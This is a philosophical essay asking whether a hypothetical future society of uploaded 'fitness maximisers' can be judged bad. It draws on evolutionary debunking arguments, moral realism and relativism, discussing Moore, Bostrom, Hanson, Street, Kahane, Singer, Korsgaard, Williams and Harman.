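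The argument shows that facts about what evolution favours can't establish a moral conclusion by themselves, but not that the conclusion is false. Moore says that one could hold, without fallacy, that evolution has been progress, or that more evolved creatures happen also to be better off. But one would first have to work out what is good, after which evolution would add little. He also allows that we might learn from the theory of evolution what we can achieve and by what means.

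Someone could also propose that fitness is the only good without claiming that "good" means fitness. Moore's argument about meaning wouldn't refute that proposal, just as it wouldn't refute the proposal that only pleasure is good. Later philosophers added that two expressions can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing. Water is H₂O, for example, although people once wondered whether it was. But chemists had evidence that explained why water behaves as it does. A defender of fitness would need comparable evidence about goodness, and the survival of the fittest can't provide it, because its moral significance is what we are trying to establish.

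Moore doubts that Spencer consistently held the view Moore is attacking. Elsewhere Spencer says that more life is better provided it contains a surplus of agreeable feeling, which makes pleasure at least part of his standard. But if pleasure is the only good, the larger quantity of life may be worse. If a billion copies each have one unit of pleasure in their lives and ten million musicians each have 200, the copies have one billion units in total and the musicians have two billion. A hedonist should then prefer the musicians, although the copies outnumber them a hundred to one.

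### The belief in progress

In *The Biological Sciences Can Act as a Ground for Ethics*, the philosopher of biology Michael Ruse (2009) explains why many supporters of evolutionary ethics found Moore's criticism unimpressive. He has some sympathy for them, and thinks social Darwinism, the older tradition of basing morals and policy on evolution, has more merit than its reputation suggests. But he accepts that it fails to justify its moral claims.

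His examples show how little thinkers in this tradition agreed about what to do. In 1851 Spencer attacked poor relief because he thought it encouraged incompetent people to multiply, and he wanted the state to leave the economy alone. Julian Huxley, T. H. Huxley's grandson, drew the opposite conclusion from evolution. He wanted scientists to help plan society, and he praised the Tennessee Valley Authority, the American government's system of dams. The biologist Edward O. Wilson argued for saving the rainforests.

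Wilson answered the charge that he was moving from "is" to "ought" by saying that scientists often move from one kind of talk to another, as when they start with molecules bouncing around a container and end with temperature and pressure. He thought we could likewise move from "humans need the forests" to "we ought to preserve the forests". But physicists have a tested theory connecting the motion of molecules with temperature. Wilson's inference seems natural because we already believe that human needs matter, whereas nobody infers from a virus's need for hosts that we ought to provide them.

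According to Ruse, these writers actually relied on the premise of progress. They all believed that evolution moves from what has little or no value to what has more, so helping it along is good. Spencer saw the same movement from the simple to the complex in the Earth, living things, government and art. Wilson pointed to a billion years in which bodies, brains and societies grew.

Adding that premise removes the fallacy, but the premise is doubtful. Ruse sees no clear, measurable sense in which natural selection produces progress. We can rank humans highest, but nothing in biology rules out choosing dogs or buttercups instead. The AIDS virus is far more successful than the gorilla, but nobody thinks it is more valuable. Ruse also quotes Stephen Jay Gould's suggestion that conscious beings like us would never have evolved if a cosmic catastrophe had not killed the dinosaurs.

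Believers in progress admired the variety of activities, the intelligence and the cooperation that evolution had produced, so they were judging evolution by standards they already had. If evolution went on to produce fitness maximisers with no music, friendship or play, someone with those standards would have to say that progress had stopped.

### Fitness as a standard in its own right

Bostrom also argues against valuing fitness itself rather than progress. He suspects that few people would openly defend the idea that fitter beings deserve the world's resources more, but that it survives in vaguer thoughts about the natural order. His counterexample is a plague that kills all mammals. The germs would have proved fitter, but he says their victory would not be a good thing.

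The germ could survive by also living harmlessly in birds, which answers the objection that a germ with no hosts left soon dies out and so wasn't very fit in the long run. A better objection is that germs have no values, so their victory isn't a victory for one set of values over another. Imagine instead that a gentle people meets a people who torture their prisoners. The torturers carry a disease to which only they are immune, and within a year the gentle people are all dead. Cruel values have replaced gentle ones, but only because of the torturers' immunity. Even if the torturers had won through cruelty, by frightening every neighbour into surrender, it is hard to see why that would count in favour of cruelty.

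Fitness also depends partly on rules that people can change. Bostrom points out that laws and institutions help determine which types flourish, and that a society could tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic agents. Suppose the uploads vote on such a tax. If it passes and the government can enforce it, the music lovers will be the fittest, and if it fails, the drudges will be. A voter who believes the fittest values are the best can't use this belief to decide how to vote, because the values of whichever group became fittest would then count as best.

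Ethical fitnessism, which has present-day defenders, avoids this difficulty by giving each individual a separate aim. Each person should maximise the long-term survival of the genes that influence their own behaviour, wherever those genes are. The best argument for it is that other values undermine themselves. If hedonists one day invent entertainment that no one can resist, they may neglect their own survival, and hedonism will disappear with them. People who aim at long-term survival have a reason to avoid such traps. Fitnessism needn't be brutal. Humans share most of their genes, so each of us has a stake in preventing nuclear war and limiting violence.

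One critic asked whether this was a moral theory or only a personal taste, like a liking for chocolate. The reply was that a follower does judge other people, by how they affect the survival of the follower's own genes. But then two unrelated rivals will each call the other's success bad, and neither judgement has more authority. The theory doesn't give the society of copies a defence against its human critics, because by its standard a woman should oppose the copies if they would displace her relatives and carry on none of her genes.

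A value also doesn't fail just because the people who hold it die out. Bostrom mentions the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose supporters have given up having children and so have a fitness of zero. They may well be wrong about whether humanity should end, but their childlessness isn't evidence that they are. If everyone joined them, they would achieve their aim, and their view would disappear with them. Bostrom also cites research in which university-educated women had 35% lower fitness than women with less than seven years of schooling, but hardly anyone would take this as evidence that universities are harmful.

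### Hanson's Neo Social Darwinism

Hanson defends a more careful position in *Neo Social Darwinism*, a post on Overcoming Bias. If you want some outcome, X, to continue long after you die, then for most X you will have to promote something now that lasts, or leads to other things that last, and that tends to promote X later. Natural selection is our main account of what lasts, so you can use it to choose what to promote. Hanson makes no claim about what anyone should ultimately want.

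Suppose a musician wants people to be playing string quartets in 500 years, so she founds a school. If the school has a 1% chance of closing each year, its chance of surviving 500 years is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. Now suppose each school also has a 2% chance per year of founding another. The expected number of schools grows by 1% a year and reaches about 145 after 500 years. Bad luck early on could still wipe them all out, but her prospects are much better if her school reproduces. Hanson says a common way to promote something is to promote the evolution of more people like you, since your wanting it suggests that they will want it too.

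Moore allowed this use of evolution, as a guide to means, and thought it rare for anyone to claim only that much. Hanson concedes that it places no limit on ultimate ends. But he says evolutionary considerations will shape your strategy so thoroughly that they will seem nearly as important as the end you are pursuing. People are poor at telling their most important means from their ends, so "evolving well will seem a lot like an ultimate end".

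This may well be right as a prediction about psychology. Money is useful for almost every purpose, and some people end up hoarding it, but we don't think a miser has discovered the true value of money. We can tell a means from an end by looking at cases where we get one without the other. Suppose the musician's schools compete for pupils, and those that replace quartets with accountancy attract more of them. After 500 years there are 145 flourishing schools, and nobody in them can play the violin. The musician should be delighted if the schools' survival had become her end, but if she still wanted quartets, the schools have failed, and on a larger scale because they multiplied.

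Hanson could reply that people do better if they treat survival as sacred, because anyone who asks whether it still serves X will find excuses to spend resources too soon. That could be good advice for a musician whose schools will probably keep teaching music. But the reason to follow it is still that it serves X, and that reason disappears once the schools switch to teaching accountancy.

The same distinction matters for war and genocide, which critics associate with social Darwinism. Hanson argues that an evolutionary analysis doesn't obviously support them, though he admits he can't guarantee that it never will. Victims and bystanders may retaliate, the targets might have made better allies, and a culture can gain by keeping its principles even when breaking them looks advantageous. Someone whose principles forbid genocide has a firmer objection, because it doesn't depend on whether the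 killing would succeed. Hanson answers that she may not always obey her principles and that cultural evolution may long outlive them, but neither point would show that the principles are mistaken.

### How a culture reached its morals

Hanson makes one stronger claim in passing, that it makes much less sense to think of morals as independent of evolution now that we see each culture's morals as a product of its cultural evolution. A reader objected that this confuses a moral theory with the process by which people arrived at it. A moral realist will say that the theory is as independent of evolution as physics is, although cultures learn both through an evolutionary process. Newton's education explains how he could formulate a law of gravity, but the planets would have moved the same way if he had never gone to school.

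The objection is right that explaining how a culture came to believe something doesn't settle whether the belief is true. But the objection doesn't establish that morality resembles physics. Some things do depend on a culture's history, such as which side of the road its people should drive on. If morality is more like traffic rules, that history matters a great deal. The reader's further claim that our own culture has come very near the truth about morality also needs an argument, and fitness maximisers could say the same of theirs.

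A realist might instead argue that the spread of a moral outlook is some evidence that it is true, as it is for a physical theory. True physics helps a culture win because it lets people build better bridges and weapons. But a belief that foreigners' suffering doesn't matter might also help a culture win, by making conquest easier, whether or not the belief was true. To treat victory as evidence of moral truth, we would need a reason to think that better morals usually win, which is the belief in progress again.

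Selection limits which values will still have followers in the distant future, so anyone with long-term hopes should take it seriously. Music lovers who can't protect themselves won't get a musical future by wanting one. But several values may survive selection equally well. The settlers who postpone their theatres do as well under selection as those who want only copies, so someone who prefers either the theatres or the copies needs a reason other than evolutionary success.

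## Is there a standard independent of every point of view?

Winning the competition doesn't make the fitness maximisers' values better, but there might be a standard that holds regardless of what anyone values, and their society might fail it. Moral realists think such a standard exists. Charles Darwin described a case in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that makes it look hard to find.

Darwin thought that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect was about as developed as ours. Suppose a hungry animal takes a companion's food. Hunger soon passes and is hard to recall vividly, while the social instinct is always present, so when the animal later remembers what it did, it feels dissatisfied. But he didn't expect every such animal to acquire the same conscience as ours. If people grew up under the same conditions as hive bees, he wrote, unmarried females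 would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would interfere. A woman who spared her brother out of momentary pity would presumably feel guilty afterwards.

The example appalled the writer and campaigner Frances Power Cobbe. According to the Darwin Correspondence Project, she thought it implied an abolition of moral principles. She wrote that general acceptance of Darwin's theory would sound "the knell of the virtue of mankind". The philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who was calmer, wrote that "a superior bee, we may feel sure, would aspire to a milder solution", meaning a milder way to limit the population. Darwin answered both in his second edition. He doubted that the bees would be any milder, since many human societies had dealt with the same problem by killing infant girls. He also said that Cobbe had overlooked that bees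 acquired their instincts for the good of the community.

This doesn't really answer Cobbe, because a practice can benefit a hive and still be wrong. Sidgwick's remark is more useful to a realist, since it suggests that a bee that thought hard enough would see beyond its upbringing. But Sidgwick assumed that a superior bee would be superior by his own standards, whereas a bee that improved by the standards of bees might only become better at killing its brothers.

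Darwin's bees aren't fitness maximisers, since they feel a duty to the hive, but a realist can treat the two societies alike. On this view, the bees are wrong about killing and the copies are wrong to think that only fitness matters, even if nobody in either society ever finds out. We could be just as badly mistaken, because if the truth about value doesn't depend on what anybody thinks, being human doesn't guarantee that we know it.

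### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Sharon Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, turned this last worry into an argument against realism. She starts from the premise that natural selection has enormously influenced our evaluative attitudes, which for her include desires and feelings of approval as well as considered judgements. A creature that saw danger as a reason to go ahead would run off cliffs, and one that saw kinship as a reason to attack would kill its young. In nearly every culture, people think they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Chimpanzees also seem to feel some pull towards helping those who have groomed them or shared food.

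Street thinks selection acted on unreflective tendencies, which then influenced the judgements people made. She doesn't suppose that anyone inherits a belief in gratitude. If we had evolved more like lions, females might not hold it against a male if he killed their offspring. If we had evolved more like social insects, we might consider our own survival good only when it was useful to the community.

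A realist has to explain how this influence is related to truths that don't depend on our attitudes. Suppose there is no relation. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We might arrive, but only by extraordinary luck. If selection would have made us believe that pain is bad whether or not it is, then

*P(we believe pain is bad, given that it is) = P(we believe pain is bad, given that it isn't)*

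and the fact that we believe it is no evidence that it's true. (Many realists think that basic moral truths are necessary, like those of arithmetic. If so, it is unclear what we are supposed to imagine when we imagine that pain isn't bad.)

People have reflected on their values for thousands of years and changed many of them, and Street agrees that reflection has had a large influence. But reflection doesn't give us an independent guide, because we can only assess one value by relying on others, and selection influenced those too. She compares this to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools.

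If there is a relation, the realist has to say that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise evaluative truths, much as it favoured fast cheetahs. Street calls this the tracking account and assesses it as a scientific hypothesis. Her rival hypothesis, the adaptive link account, is that people who judged that they should care for their children tended to do so, and therefore left more descendants. On this account, the judgement has the same kind of function as the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface.

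Street thinks her hypothesis is clearly better than the tracking account. It is simpler, because it doesn't need independent truths. It is also clearer, because noticing a predator obviously helps an animal survive, but it is hard to see how noticing a moral truth would. And it explains more. People everywhere tend to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group, which makes sense if the tendency directed help towards relatives and those likely to return it. The tracking account can explain this tendency only if outsiders really do matter less, which many of us no longer believe.

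Artiga (2015) disputes her verdict in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, arguing that the three main objections to a tracking account all fail. Tracking looks most plausible if goodness is identical with some natural property that our ancestors had a reason to notice, such as whatever helps people to live together. Street replies that we would still have to find out which natural property goodness is, and could do so only by relying on the judgements that selection has influenced.

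Our two societies illustrate her point. Suppose humans use "good" for whatever makes lives happy and friendly, while the copies use it for whatever spreads their lines. Each society detects its own property very reliably. If realism is true, they disagree about the same thing, and at least one of them is wrong. But they could agree on every fact about happiness and copying and still not know which.

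Street finds it implausible that most of our evaluative judgements are mistaken, so she rejects realism. On one anti-realist view she describes, what people have reason to do depends on which of their judgements would survive scrutiny in light of their other judgements. This would explain why selection led us to think we have reason to avoid breaking our bones and we do in fact have that reason. People can still make mistakes, because some of their judgements may conflict with others they would keep. But on this view, a fitness maximiser whose attitudes all supported one another would not be mistaken to value fitness.

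### Does the dilemma affect both societies equally?

The copies' values seem at least as vulnerable as ours. Human values come from a mixture of selection, culture and accident, but if Hanson is right, the copies want fitness because beings who want it outcompete the others. A copy that believed fitness was the only good, and then learned this history, would have to admit that its ancestors would have come to believe this even if it were false.

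Human critics can't take much comfort from this. Street says that any sufficiently large influence on our values, not just natural selection, raises the same problem. Our love of music may be a by-product of a brain that evolved for other purposes. It would then owe less to selection than our love of our children does, but we'd have no more reason to think it tracked the truth.

The copies may be in a safer position, because a copy needn't believe that fitness is good. It may just want more copies, as a thirsty person can want a drink without believing that drinking is good. Learning where a belief came from can undermine its justification, but learning where a desire came from can't undermine the desire in that way. Someone who says that the copies' society is bad, whatever anyone thinks of it, is making a claim that the argument threatens. A copy makes such a claim only if it says that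 its society is good in the same sense.

Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, stresses that debunking arguments, which trace a belief to a source that doesn't track the truth, take away our justification for the belief without showing that it is false. Suppose that realism is true and that selection has no relation to moral truth. Then the five-step argument that nothing justifies calling the society bad has a false third step, that a society is objectionable only from some point of view. Its conclusion is still true, because nobody can justify a judgement either way. But the conclusion is no longer reassuring to the society's defender, because the society might be dreadful without its members or critics being able to tell.

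### Enoch's reply

In *The Epistemological Challenge to Metanormative Realism* (2010), David Enoch offered realists an explanation of how our beliefs could agree with independent moral truths. Two clocks can agree without either affecting the other if the same person set them both, and Enoch proposes a similarly indirect link. He assumes that survival or reproductive success is at least somewhat good. Selection gave our ancestors beliefs that tended to promote it, so those beliefs tended to recommend things that really were somewhat good, even though nobody detected their goodness. Enoch concedes that a little luck remains, since selection happened to push us towards something good. But this is much less luck than we would need to arrive at each moral truth separately.

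Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues by cases instead. Kahane explains the argument using pain. If pain is bad, selection gave us a true belief by making us think so. If it isn't, our evaluative beliefs are systematically mistaken, but they would be so whatever their history, and realists have always had to allow for that possibility. Skarsaune concludes that evolution raises no new problem for the realist in either case.

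These replies can seem circular, because they assume a moral truth to show that we could know moral truths. Their defenders answer that we also can't show that our eyesight is reliable without trusting our perceptions. If we may never rely on a belief while defending beliefs of the same kind, we'll end up doubting nearly everything.

This is a good answer to a general sceptic, but it doesn't help anyone decide between two societies. Fitness maximisers could assume that fitness is the only good, observe that selection made them value it, and conclude that selection had led them to the truth. If reproductive success is somewhat good, as Enoch assumes, they are right about one thing, and their critics have to show that they are missing something else.

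### The point of view of the universe

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer look for a moral belief that selection can't explain. They begin with Sidgwick, who found two principles that both seemed self-evident on reflection. According to rational egoism, each of us has reason to pursue our own good. According to universal benevolence, nobody's good matters more than anybody else's "from the point of view of the universe". As Hauskeller (2015) explains, we are then rationally required to follow both principles, with no rational way to decide what to do when they clash. Sidgwick never solved this problem, which he called the dualism of practical reason.

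Sidgwick's phrase "the point of view of the universe" describes how things look to someone who disregards which of the people involved she is. Thomas Nagel, in a 1986 book, called the limit of this detachment the view from nowhere. A woman with a headache can think of it as somebody's headache, and of herself as the person who happens to have it. Nagel argues that the headache still seems bad from this detached view, and that it seems to give anyone a reason to want it to stop.

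De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, argue that benevolence survives Street's critique while egoism does not. Selection would plainly favour concern for oneself and one's family, but equal concern for every stranger looks like a handicap. They think we know the principle of benevolence through reason. Reasoning helped our ancestors to survive in many ways, and once they could reason, they could also discover truths that were of no use to them. Crisp (2025), in an article with the same title, points out that Sidgwick had made a similar reply to Darwin. Darwin's example of the bees may cast doubt on particular rules of common morality, but not on a principle as abstract as benevolence.

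Street had considered a general version of this proposal, that we can grasp moral truths as a by-product of some other ability. She says that if that ability had nothing to do with moral truth, it would be as surprising if it gave us moral knowledge as if the human eye had arisen as a side effect of something else. De Lazari-Radek and Singer can answer that an eye is a specialised organ, whereas they appeal only to general reasoning, which also gives us mathematics. Their argument therefore depends on whether benevolence is self-evident in the way simple arithmetic is.

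If it is, we have a standard that counts against the fitness maximisers. Their concern for their own lines is the kind of partiality that selection explains best. The copies can also reason at least as well as we can, so one of them, like the superior bee Sidgwick hoped for, should be able to work out for itself that its own line is no more important than its neighbour's.

### What is everyone's good?

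Kahane grants all this for the sake of argument but argues that it isn't enough, because we can't treat everyone's good equally unless we know what their good is.

Suppose a copy has spare hardware that could run 1,000 copies of its own line, 1,500 copies of a rival line, or 400 musicians who enjoy their lives. A typical fitness maximiser would choose its own line. If it came to accept universal benevolence, but still thought that having more copies was the only good for anybody, it would choose the rival line. It would choose the musicians only if it also believed that enjoyment was good and that copying wasn't. So benevolence might stop the copies from favouring their own lines without giving them any reason to value enjoyment. A clan of clones with no rivals might not have to change at all, since its members already treat one another's copies impartially.

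The copies' critics therefore also need some belief about well-being, and Kahane argues that evolution can explain these beliefs more easily than almost any others. An animal that enjoyed breaking its bones would leave very few descendants, so we'd expect evolution to make us think pain is bad whether or not it is. If an evolutionary explanation is enough to undermine our belief in partiality, it should also undermine our belief that suffering is bad.

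De Lazari-Radek and Singer acknowledge the problem but reply that if evolution can explain every theory of well-being, we can't prefer one on the ground that it alone escapes such an explanation. Kahane compares this to cult members who disagree about why their leader is great, then discover that they all believe he is great only because someone brainwashed them. They shouldn't resume their disagreement as if nothing had happened.

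Some beliefs about well-being might survive. Kahane suggests that the best candidates are those furthest from anything selection would favour, such as the belief that the good life consists of ascetic contemplation or of celibate communion with God. Someone who judged the fitness maximisers by that standard would condemn them, but she would also have to condemn most of human life, and she would have no objection to suffering. That is not the standard people have in mind when the copies horrify them.

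A utilitarian might insist that reason shows suffering to be bad, however we came to believe it, but a parent can say the same about owing more to her own children. Either of them might also use Enoch's or Skarsaune's reply. If the utilitarian gives up realism instead, evolution no longer threatens either belief. Kahane concludes that the evolutionary argument either undermines too much or doesn't even defeat partiality.

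Other critics doubt that selection explains egoism any better than benevolence. Crisp (2016), in *Rossian pluralism, egoism and pleasure*, argues that the two are equally vulnerable to debunking, and Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, also thinks that benevolence is open to it. Crisp (2025) points out that we'd expect selection to favour concern for one's relatives with some bias towards oneself, which is neither pure egoism nor pure benevolence. He adds that a bias towards oneself may well be useful, but arithmetic is useful too, and that doesn't make us doubt that 7 + 5 = 12.

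Crisp has nevertheless moved some way towards de Lazari-Radek and Singer. He asks us to imagine visiting two planets. The beings on one are prepared to sacrifice value for no reason. Those on the other willingly give up their own good for others and don't care who receives it. He finds the first group's rationality more doubtful than the second's. He now thinks no reasonable person could deny that there is a reason to produce the most happiness when everything else is equal.

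The fitness maximisers would agree that wasting value is irrational, but they think concerts waste it. A better test is to offer a copy two worlds that contain the same lines in the same numbers and differ only in how happy everyone is. The copy would lose nothing by choosing the happier world, but it would see no reason to. Many of us would feel that it was missing something obvious, and this is probably the realist's best case. But the case relies on our belief that happiness is valuable, so Kahane's question about where we got that belief applies directly.

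Crisp ends by recommending that philosophers who are equally well placed to judge suspend judgement when they disagree, though their own views will go on seeming true to them. If well-informed fitness maximisers would be as well placed as we are, the same advice would apply to them and to us.

### Whether pain is bad in itself

Street discusses pain at length because it is one of the strongest temptations to realism. She asks what a realist means by "pain". If pain is a sensation one could in principle enjoy, as people enjoy a massage, then a patient with a broken leg could take a drug and come to like the feeling. He would still have reason to let the leg heal, because he needs to walk, but it's hard to believe that the feeling itself would give him a reason to get rid of it. If instead a sensation counts as pain only when the creature that has it feels some push to make it stop, Street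 argues, then its badness depends partly on the creature's own attitude.

Realists such as Nagel and Parfit can accept this, because they claim that pain is bad whatever anyone believes about it, not that it would be bad even if nobody minded it. Whether this counts as realism is partly a question of terminology, but the point bears on the worker who spent 24,000 hours checking accounts.

If the worker was in agony, then on Street's second definition it felt a push to make the agony stop. That push was an attitude about something other than fitness, so the worker was not quite as single-minded as the first step of the argument requires. On reflection it might have dismissed the push as irrelevant, as a monk might dismiss his hunger during a fast, but a critic who complained about its agony would still be starting from something the worker itself minded. If it felt no such push, it wasn't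 in pain, and the critic would need another complaint. The badness of pain may therefore be the standard that carries over most easily from our society to theirs, but it is no objection to a society whose members don't suffer, and it gives nobody a reason to want them to play music.

### Could agency itself supply a standard?

Some philosophers hope to avoid the problem of detecting independent truths by showing that merely acting for reasons commits an agent to certain values. Every agent would then have to accept those values, wherever its other values came from.

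The best-known attempt is Christine Korsgaard's, in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). She argues that a reflective being can't simply act on its urges, because it can ask whether an urge gives it a reason to act. It answers by appealing to a practical identity, a description under which it values itself, such as being a mother or a citizen. It can give up any particular identity, but if it had none, it would have no reason to do one thing rather than another. It needs these identities because it is a reflective agent, so Korsgaard argues that treating any of them as a source of reasons commits it to valuing itself as an agent. She adds that reasons are essentially shareable, so it must value other agents too.

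A fitness maximiser would have to accept some of this. It can't act unless it takes the means to its ends and avoids plans that defeat one another, but it already does both better than we do. It could also say that its practical identity is being the founder of a line. It would be less willing to value itself as an agent except as a means, since the worker gave up its machine as soon as doing so would save a hundred copies. It could also reject the last step. A chess player understands that her opponent has a reason to take her queen, but this gives her no reason to help.

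Even if Korsgaard's argument works, it may not justify condemning every society of fitness maximisers. It would condemn lines that destroyed one another's hardware, because they would fail to value other agents. But the members of a peaceful clan could fully respect one another's agency and still have no friends, games or art.

Enoch objected to this whole approach in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). Suppose certain aims are part of what it is to be an agent. We can then imagine a "shmagent", which does something very like acting but lacks those aims. Enoch asks why anyone should care about being an agent rather than a shmagent. If there is a reason, it can't come from agency itself, so the argument has not explained where reasons come from.

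Korsgaard's defenders reply that nobody can stand outside agency and ask why they should be an agent, because anyone who asks for a reason is already deliberating, and deliberating is part of what agents do. But being unable to leave a game wouldn't by itself give us a reason to care about winning it. And suppose being an agent did require caring about strangers. A fitness maximiser would then rather be a shmagent, something like an agent but without that requirement, if that let it leave more copies of itself.

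### Agents who make no mistakes

In a later article, *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Street considers "ideally coherent eccentrics", agents with very strange aims who make no error of fact or logic. One, from Parfit, is a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to what will happen to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a future Tuesday over a slight pain on a Wednesday. Another, from Allan Gibbard, is a Caligula who wants only to make others suffer as much as possible.

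Parfit thinks that the man who doesn't care about agony on future Tuesdays is plainly irrational. Street suggests that we agree too quickly because we imagine an ordinary human being, who would almost certainly be confused or have other desires that conflicted with this indifference. She thinks we have to imagine someone quite alien, who knows exactly what Tuesday's agony will be like and whose attitudes all fit together, and that it is then much less obvious that he has a reason to care about it.

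The fitness maximisers are another such case. They are less mysterious than the man who ignores Tuesdays, because we can explain how a competitive world might produce them. We can't call them ignorant either, since the historian among them knew all about concerts and still thought them a waste.

A realist could compare the historian to a colour-blind physicist who knows all about light but can't see that a tomato is red. But colour-blind people can discover that they are missing something. If two cards look the same to a colour-blind man, he can shuffle them behind his back and find that other people still tell them apart every time. We have no comparable test that would convince the historian. If many people independently told it that music mattered, it could attribute their agreement to their common ancestry.

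The eccentrics are also a problem for Street's view. It implies that a coherent Caligula has no reason of his own to stop torturing people, and many of us are more certain that he has one than we are of any metaethical theory. Kahane similarly argues that any metaethical view would lose much of its plausibility if it implied that we don't know suffering is bad. Such convictions carry some weight, because we have to judge philosophical theories partly by what they imply. But a society of coherent Caligulas could be just as certain that suffering is good, so the strength of our conviction can't by itself show which side is right.

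### What a realist would have to show

To justify condemning the fitness maximisers, realists would have to show both that there are independent truths about value and that those truths count against them. If it were an independent truth that only reproduction mattered, realists would have to condemn the musicians. If only suffering is bad, they would have no objection to a society whose members felt nothing. And if Enoch is right that survival is somewhat good, they would have to weigh whatever is wrong with the society against the survival of a billion copies.

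The realist would also need a reason to think we are better placed than the copies to know these truths. In physics, people with rival theories can agree on an experiment. The closest equivalent in ethics might be people with very different starting points arriving at the same values. De Lazari-Radek and Singer claim some agreement of this kind, citing leading Jewish, Christian, Confucian, Buddhist and Hindu thinkers who recommended benevolence. Crisp replies that most of them had in mind duties tied to particular roles and relationships, which are far from the point of view of the universe. Those thinkers were also all human, so shared sympathies might explain as much of their agreement as reasoning does.

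We would have much better evidence if beings who started out wanting only fitness kept coming to value happiness or friendship when they reflected. We would first have to rule out other explanations, such as that kind words helped them attract allies. We would also want to know that humans who reflected as carefully didn't move towards valuing fitness alone. But there are no fitness maximisers to ask, and Street's eccentrics give us some reason to expect that they would go on making copies however long they reflected. For now, a realist who condemns their society relies on much the same convictions about pain, friendship and music as an anti-realist who dislikes it, and adds that those convictions are true whatever anyone thinks.

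## Can we condemn their values from our own point of view?

If the realists are wrong and nothing is good or bad apart from what somebody cares about, a visitor who misses the concerts has only her own values to judge the copies by. Their historian likewise has only its own values when it calls concerts a waste. Most philosophers who have tried to do without realism think she can still judge the copies, although people often conclude that she shouldn't. These philosophers differ over how much she may say.

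### Does relativism require tolerance?

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought the popular form of relativism was possibly the most absurd view in moral philosophy. In *Interlude*, a short chapter of his 1972 book *Morality*, he breaks it into three claims: that "right" can only mean "right for a given society", that what is right for a society is whatever helps it to function, and that people in one society are therefore wrong to condemn the values of another or interfere with them.

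Relativists who conclude that it is wrong to condemn other societies are using "wrong" in a non-relative sense, which is inconsistent with their opening claim. If right and wrong are always relative to a society, they can say only that condemning others is wrong for some society, such as ours, and that depends on what condemning them does for ours. In Williams's example, people start by saying that human sacrifice was right for the Ashanti of West Africa, and end by saying that outsiders had no business interfering, which isn't relative to any society.

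A relativist can likewise say that endless work is right for the copies, but it doesn't follow that the visitor must accept it. If she values tolerance, she has to weigh it against her other values. The copies probably don't value tolerance. If dismantling her concert hall would free enough hardware for a thousand of them, then by their own values they should dismantle it.

Williams also asks what it means for a society to survive. If we define a society partly by its values, it trivially can't survive without them. If we mean certain people and their descendants, they can usually survive the loss of their values, just as the Welsh wouldn't die out if they forgot Welsh. Fitness maximisers would care about their descendants, but those descendants might do perfectly well if they came to value things other than fitness, such as playing the violin.

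If societies really disagree about morality, they can also disagree about how to regard other societies. Williams describes the soldiers who went to Mexico with Cortés and were horrified by the temples where the Aztecs sacrificed people. He thinks it would be absurd to call their horror merely parochial, because it showed that they regarded the Aztecs as men rather than wild animals. To say that the Spaniards had no right to be there is itself to make a non-relative judgement. Even if that judgement is correct, it doesn't mean they had to stand by, just as a burglar who finds the owner of the house trying to murder somebody isn't obliged to stand by because he is trespassing.

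Williams grants that many people have interfered with other societies when they shouldn't have, often more brutally than anything they were trying to stop. This is a good reason to be careful about interfering, but a much weaker reason not to judge.

### Judging the copies and advising them

Gilbert Harman's *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975) avoids the inconsistency by treating only inner judgements as relative. These say that a particular person ought to do something or was wrong to have done something. Harman thinks they imply that the person has a reason to act as we say, and that such reasons come from an implicit agreement with others to live by certain rules. His example is a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who was raised to respect members of the "family" and despise everyone else. The employee has orders to kill a bank manager, and our moral arguments would merely amuse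 him. Harman thinks that it would be a misuse of language to say he ought not to do it, but that we can still call him a criminal and send the police after him.

Harman also imagines beings from outer space who don't care at all about human life. It would be odd to say that they ought not to hurt us, but we could regard them as dreadful enemies and fight them. By the same reasoning, the visitor may call the copies' society terrible, but she may not tell the historian that it ought to build a concert hall.

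Williams reached a similar view of reasons. *A Humanistic Discipline* (2020), a lecture on his philosophy, explains that he thought a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation, starting from what already moves them, could lead them to do it. A man who wants gin has no reason to drink from a glass of petrol, even if he thinks it is gin. If the historian wrongly believed that music slowed its work, we could give it a reason to play by correcting the mistake. But if it has the facts right and still wants only copies, we have no further argument that must move it.

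This seems to protect the worst people from criticism, because the less someone cares about others, the fewer things we can say they ought not to do. Harman can answer that "ought" is too weak a word for such people and that we can still use stronger ones. Besides, the visitor wants to know whether the historian's world is worth bringing about more than she wants to reform the historian. The people who need her answer are those who share enough of her values to act on it.

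### Does distance matter?

Williams did defend one form of relativism, the relativism of distance. It depends on whether an outlook is a real option, meaning that we could come to live by it in our actual circumstances without losing our grip on reality or deceiving ourselves on a large scale. Nobody today could live as a Bronze Age chief or a medieval samurai, because the world that made those lives possible has gone. Our confrontation with their outlooks is merely notional, and Williams saw little point in calling them right or wrong. He doubted that imagining oneself as Kant at the court of King Arthur, disapproving of its injustices, does anything for one's ethical thought. According to *A Humanistic Discipline*, he later made explicit that this relativism applies only across history, not between cultures that exist at the same time.

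The fitness maximisers are thousands of years away, if they ever exist, and hardly any of us could sincerely live as one. A man who tried to care about nothing except his descendants would still miss his friends, and would have to deceive himself about it. Judging the fitness maximisers might therefore be as pointless as it would be for Kant to judge King Arthur's court.

But their outlook could become a real option for someone. If an upload deleted its love of music to avoid bankruptcy, it would live sanely afterwards, in a world that suited its new desires. It would need words like "better" and "worse" to decide whether to delete that love. Our views about King Arthur can't help his peasants, but people alive now may affect whether any upload faces that choice.

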